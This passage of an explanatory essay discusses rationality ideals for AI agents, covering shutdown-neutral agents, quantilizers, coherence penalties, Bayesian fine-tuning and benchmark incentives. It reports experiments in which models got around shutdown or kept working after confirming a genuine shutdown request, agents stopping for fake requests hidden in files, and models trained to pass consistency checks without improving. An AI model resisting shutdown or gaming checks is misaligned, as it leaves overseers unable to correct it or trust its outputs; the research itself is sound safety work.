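Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up a different axiom, continuity. They would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's task, so that no amount of success could make up for ignoring it. This violates continuity because even a tiny risk of ignoring the instruction would outweigh any success. Taken literally, the rule could be impractical, since an agent would have to abandon its work if doing so reduced its chance of missing a shutdown instruction by even one in a billion.

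### Choosing well, but not best

A quantilizer is an agent that chooses at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2016 to get useful work from a system whose utility function may be wrong.

Suppose a shop asks an AI system for a plan to increase profits. A quantilizer starts with the plans an ordinary manager might come up with, weighted by how likely the manager would be to choose each. It ranks them by predicted profit and picks at random from the top 10%. If one in a million of the manager's plans involves poisoning a competitor's stock, the quantilizer's chance of picking such a plan is at most one in 100,000. A maximiser that considered every possible plan would choose a poisoning plan if it had the highest predicted profit.

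More generally, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was to begin with. A smaller fraction gives better predicted results but weaker protection. If predicted profits are spread evenly from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Average predicted profit | How much likelier a harmful plan can become |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary manager | 50 | Unchanged |
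| Top 10% | 95 | 10 times |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | 100 times |
| Maximiser | 100 | No limit |

Closing the 10% quantilizer's 5-point shortfall would remove the limit on harmful plans, but a regret test would count the shortfall as a fault.

The limit gives less protection when more of the manager's starting plans are harmful. If one in 100 is harmful, the agent's chance of choosing a harmful plan could rise to one in ten. The limit also weakens if the agent chooses each step of a plan separately, because the tenfold increases multiply and a harmful sequence of six steps could become a million times as likely. The agent would have to choose the whole plan at once to keep the limit at ten.

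### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that having preferences only between trajectories of the same length imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 1,000, the first agent would collect 1,000 and the second would average 501. Both would still have perfect Usefulness, because that measure compares an agent only with others that ran for the same time.

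Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, jailed or not, they would be richer if they hadn't paid their taxes. This reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that paying lowers the chance of jail. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. The tax dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The neutral agent has no matching preference for running longer, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

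This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but not that it performs poorly, since the user still loses the coins. The loss is largest when the agent controls how long it runs, so a developer could avoid much of it by fixing the running time for each task. A fixed running time wouldn't help when staying on takes effort. For example, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot has no reason to spend time recharging. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness, and plan to test how well neutral agents do when running time isn't fixed.

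Thorstad also doubts that the problem has been established, at least for the most important case, where an agent would cause a catastrophe by carrying on. Thornley's proof describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on a walk and still drop it when told. For an AI agent, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes would have a reason not to ignore it.

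Thorstad also considers the experimental evidence thin. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

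Thornley presents neutrality as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. An agent that respects people's wishes wouldn't need it, so Thorstad's argument is mainly relevant to how often neutrality would be needed, and therefore to how much performance is worth giving up for it.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, provide broader evidence in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7% of the time on the command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 almost always stopped. Some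 agents confirmed that a request was genuine and kept working anyway, often writing that they had work to finish.

These results support Thorstad because most models nearly always stopped and no test involved a catastrophe. They also show that clear, verifiable requests don't always work. But neutrality would address only some of the failures. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason the models gave for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious, and an agent can have that doubt without caring how long it runs.

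Making agents more obedient to remove the doubt risks making them obey fake shutdown requests too. Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in files that the agents read and removed the agents' means of checking whether a request was genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests. Claude Fable 5 stopped for only one, but without the check it also ignored 23% of the genuine requests on command-line tasks.

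## Training models towards the ideal

Other researchers want to train models in the opposite direction, towards the ideal agent. Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly it did on its training examples. Andrews proposes adding a penalty for breaking the axioms of rational belief and choice. In its simplest form, the new target would be

total loss = ordinary loss + weight × incoherence penalty

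The penalty could be the guaranteed betting loss for beliefs, and 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index for spending choices. As in an evaluation, nobody would have to mark the model's answers. Because training works by small adjustments, the penalty should shrink gradually as the answers improve. This is why Andrews is wary of some money-pump measures, which can jump when a choice changes slightly.

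Lowering the penalty can make a correct answer wrong. This could happen to the system that gave a woman a 9% chance of having cancer and a 70% chance of not having it. A bettor who splits one unit between the two events is sure to win 0.5 × (1 − 0.79) = 0.105. If training raised both answers by 10.5 points, to 19.5% and 80.5%, the penalty would disappear and the sum of the squared errors would halve. But the 9% answer, which was correct, would more than double.

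### Two advisers with no penalty

Suppose an AI system advises people who are choosing between three funds:

| Fund | Client's expected gain | Commission for the system's owner |
|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $10 |
| B | $400 | $50 |
| C | $300 | $90 |

One version of the system ranks the funds by the client's gain (A, B, C), and another ranks them by commission (C, B, A). Both rankings are complete and transitive, so the penalty is zero for both versions. Only the ordinary loss can favour the version that serves the client, and it may fail to do so if it is based on ratings from clients who never see the commissions.

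The penalty is no better at guiding a system with inconsistent preferences. Suppose a third version picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Reversing any one of these choices removes the cycle and brings the penalty to zero, but the resulting ranking depends on which choice is reversed. It could be A-B-C, which is best for the client, or B-C-A, or C-A-B, which puts the fund with the highest commission first.

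### Copying a Bayesian's guesses

A developer can also train a model to imitate an ideal agent. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task in which a model recommends flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights with different departure times, durations, numbers of stops and prices, and recommends one. The user then reveals which flight it prefers. The model has to work out the user's preferences from these choices, and there are 624 possible users.

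Because there were so few possible users, the researchers could calculate exactly what a Bayesian would recommend. Their Bayesian Assistant began by treating every possible user as equally likely. After five rounds, it picked the user's favourite flight 81% of the time, compared with 47% for people and 33% for random guessing. Eight language models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 37% and 58%, and most of them hardly improved after the first round.

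The researchers then trained three small models in two ways. In one, the model copied an assistant that always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it copied the Bayesian Assistant, wrong guesses included. The training covered only flights, but the researchers also tested the models on hotels and on an online shop with real products. These are the final-round results for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

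| Task | Before training | Copied correct answers | Copied the Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The other two models showed the same order on every task. The shopping result is the most useful in practice, because shoppers have too many possible preferences for an exact Bayesian calculation.

A model learns more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even wrong ones, than from right answers. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because the guesses show a model how to stay uncertain. Suppose a user first chooses a $750 direct flight over a $100 flight with two stops. The user may want a short flight, few stops or even a high price. If the right answer in the next round depends on departure time, a model can't infer it from the conversation, and learning to give it anyway teaches the model little about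 using evidence. The Bayesian Assistant's guess, by contrast, always follows from what the user has shown so far.

The researchers also tested the models on choices made by 500 people, and the Bayesian-trained models did better than the Bayesian Assistant they had been trained to imitate. The Assistant's calculation assumed that users always choose according to their preferences, but people sometimes chose flights that conflicted with their stated preferences. An evaluator who scored the models by their distance from the Assistant would have counted some of the models' better recommendations as errors.

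### Bayesian in action or in belief?

A model might copy a Bayesian's recommendations without holding anything like a Bayesian's beliefs. To find out, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal activity of the trained flight models. They concentrated on the two versions of Gemma:

| Test | Copied the Bayesian | Copied correct answers |
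|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matches the Bayesian Assistant's | 84% | 69% |
| Recommendation responds correctly when researchers change the model's belief | 77% | 52% |
| Match when a formula turns the model's beliefs into recommendations | 86% | 78% |

For the second test, the researchers inserted a pattern of activity that represented a strong preference, such as for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed in exactly the cases where the Bayesian Assistant's would have. The model that had copied correct answers scored close to chance, so it seems to have made little use of its beliefs about the user.

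In a third test, researchers read each model's beliefs from its internal activity and calculated the recommendation with the highest expected utility given those beliefs. This raised the match by 9 points for the model that had copied correct answers, so that model held useful information it wasn't using. The gain was only 2 points for the Bayesian-trained model, whose remaining errors came mostly from imperfect beliefs.

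Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian-trained model is still "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". Its recommendations only partly followed the beliefs the researchers inserted. Changing its activity in a single place had no effect, so they had to alter eight layers across 33 tokens at once. They also studied only one task, so the result may not hold for other kinds of belief.

### Coherence as a side effect

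Models can become more coherent without being trained for coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. Most of the answers were names of people or places. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not consistency between answers.

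The researchers then ran Paleka and colleagues' published consistency checks on events up to 2028. The profit a trader could make from the model's contradictions fell by 15% overall, according to the paper's detailed results, although its main text gives 44%. Profit from the model breaking the rule for "both A and B" fell by 75%, but profit from probabilities for an event and its opposite that didn't add up to 1 rose by 46%. The model was trained on only 2,000 yes-or-no questions, which may partly explain these uneven results.

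Training aimed more directly at belief has also worked. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) found that small models gradually became coherent when trained on automatically generated texts.

The forecasting study also shows how a sound measure can misfire as a target. Chandak and colleagues used a score that gives a forecaster with confidence q a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. On average, honest confidence earns the most. But a forecaster whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right can expect only

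0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01

points for offering it, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When the researchers added a point for each correct answer, this fell to about 4%.

### Textbook players and real people

Ordinary training may also move models towards an ideal. Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then train it further on instructions and human preferences. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their further-trained versions, which the researchers call aligned. They measured how well each model predicted people's choices, not what the model would choose as a player.

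| What people were doing | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games with several rounds | 213 pairs | 22 pairs |
| Playing single-round games | 14 pairs | 57 pairs |
| Choosing between lotteries | 28 pairs | 62 pairs |

The counts for longer games combine four kinds of game, so a pair can appear more than once. In single-round games, aligned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices in those games were also fairly close to equilibrium. In longer games, people return favours and punish earlier slights, and aligned models were worse than base models at predicting this. In the first round of bargaining, before there was any history to respond to, aligned models predicted better in 61 pairs and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models predicted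 better in 82 pairs and aligned models in 4.

A negotiating agent with this weakness could do badly against people. Suppose it has to propose how to split $100 with someone it has already annoyed with a low offer. A purely self-interested player would accept $10, since refusing would leave them with nothing. If the agent expects this and offers $10, but the person would accept only 30% of the time, the agent earns 0.3 × $90 = $27 on average. Offering $40, which the person would accept 90% of the time, would earn it 0.9 × $60 = $54.

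Evaluators who use aligned models as stand-ins for people may have the same problem. A simulated customer who behaves like a textbook player could make an agent look safer or better at its job than it would be with real customers. The study covers only open models because companies rarely release the base versions of their closed ones.

### What a published score rewards

Once a measure appears on a public leaderboard, developers have a commercial reason to train towards it. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model this as a game. A designer publishes a score that adds up several test results with chosen weights, and a lab puts its effort where it can raise the score most cheaply. When the tests are independent of each other, the best weight for each is

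weight = value to society × ease / (ease + risk aversion × noise)

Ease is how much the result improves for a given effort, and noise is how much the result varies by chance. A risk-averse lab will invest less in a noisy test because its effort may not improve the result.

Suppose a benchmark combines a consistency test with a test of whether a system serves its user. The second is worth three times as much to society but is four times as hard to improve. Let risk aversion times noise be 1 for both. In this model, the improvement in each result is its weight multiplied by its ease:

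| Test | Value | Ease | Improvement if both weights are 1 | Best weight | Improvement with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Serving the user | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, the lab improves consistency four times as much as service to the user, and with the best weights about twice as much. The test of service still gets only half the weight its value would justify, because its result depends so much on chance. A more precise test would warrant a higher weight.

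Haupt and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to improve small models on a standard collection of test questions. Fine-tuning on example answers was cheapest for half of the questions, while more initial training on text was cheapest for only 14%. They suspect that scoring by a simple average encourages labs to focus on questions where cheap fine-tuning can improve the answers. Their model counts any rise in a test result as a real improvement, so it doesn't account for labs that train for the particular test.

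Consistency checks are especially open to that kind of training, because a developer who knows the rules can generate unlimited practice questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better, much as their adjusted forecaster did with a single rule. As remedies, they suggest choosing checks at random for each question or having a second model look for checks the first will fail. An evaluator can also keep some kinds of check out of training.

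Potash found that large gaps between a model's direct and implied answers are a warning sign of errors. Training on the checks could also close these gaps without fixing the errors, and an overseer could then no longer tell which answers to doubt.

### When coherence makes things worse

If the fund adviser from the earlier example is inconsistent and recommends fund C to 40% of clients and fund A to the rest, clients lose an average of 0.4 × $200 = $80 compared with always getting A. If training for coherence makes the system consistently maximize the client's gain, the loss falls to zero. If it makes the system consistently maximize commission, every client gets C and the average loss rises to $200.

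A penalty can also damage a safety feature. Thornley's design, for example, relies on incomplete preferences to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, and penalising incompleteness would train the agent not to have them.

Training a model towards the ideal makes it more reliable when the aim is right. The adviser would give two clients with the same needs the same advice, and a fund company couldn't change the adviser's recommendation by rewording a brochure. Businesses that combine thousands of a model's forecasts would also have fewer contradictions to sort out.

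Overseers may also find such a system easier to understand. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the models could rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much simulated users cared about features such as price. The Bayesian-trained models gave the most accurate ratings, and recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally better than those the models made directly. An overseer could read the ratings and correct a mistaken one. The belief-changing experiment suggests that such a correction is more likely to affect what a Bayesian-trained model does. But these beliefs were about flights, and the models had no incentive to hide them.

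Andrews suggests that evaluators first check whether a model's choices are coherent and then work out which beliefs and utilities would explain them. A developer could do this after training for coherence but before release, while the model is still easy to change. A few dozen choices between funds would show whether the fund adviser was ranking them by gain or by commission, unless it recognised the questions as a test.
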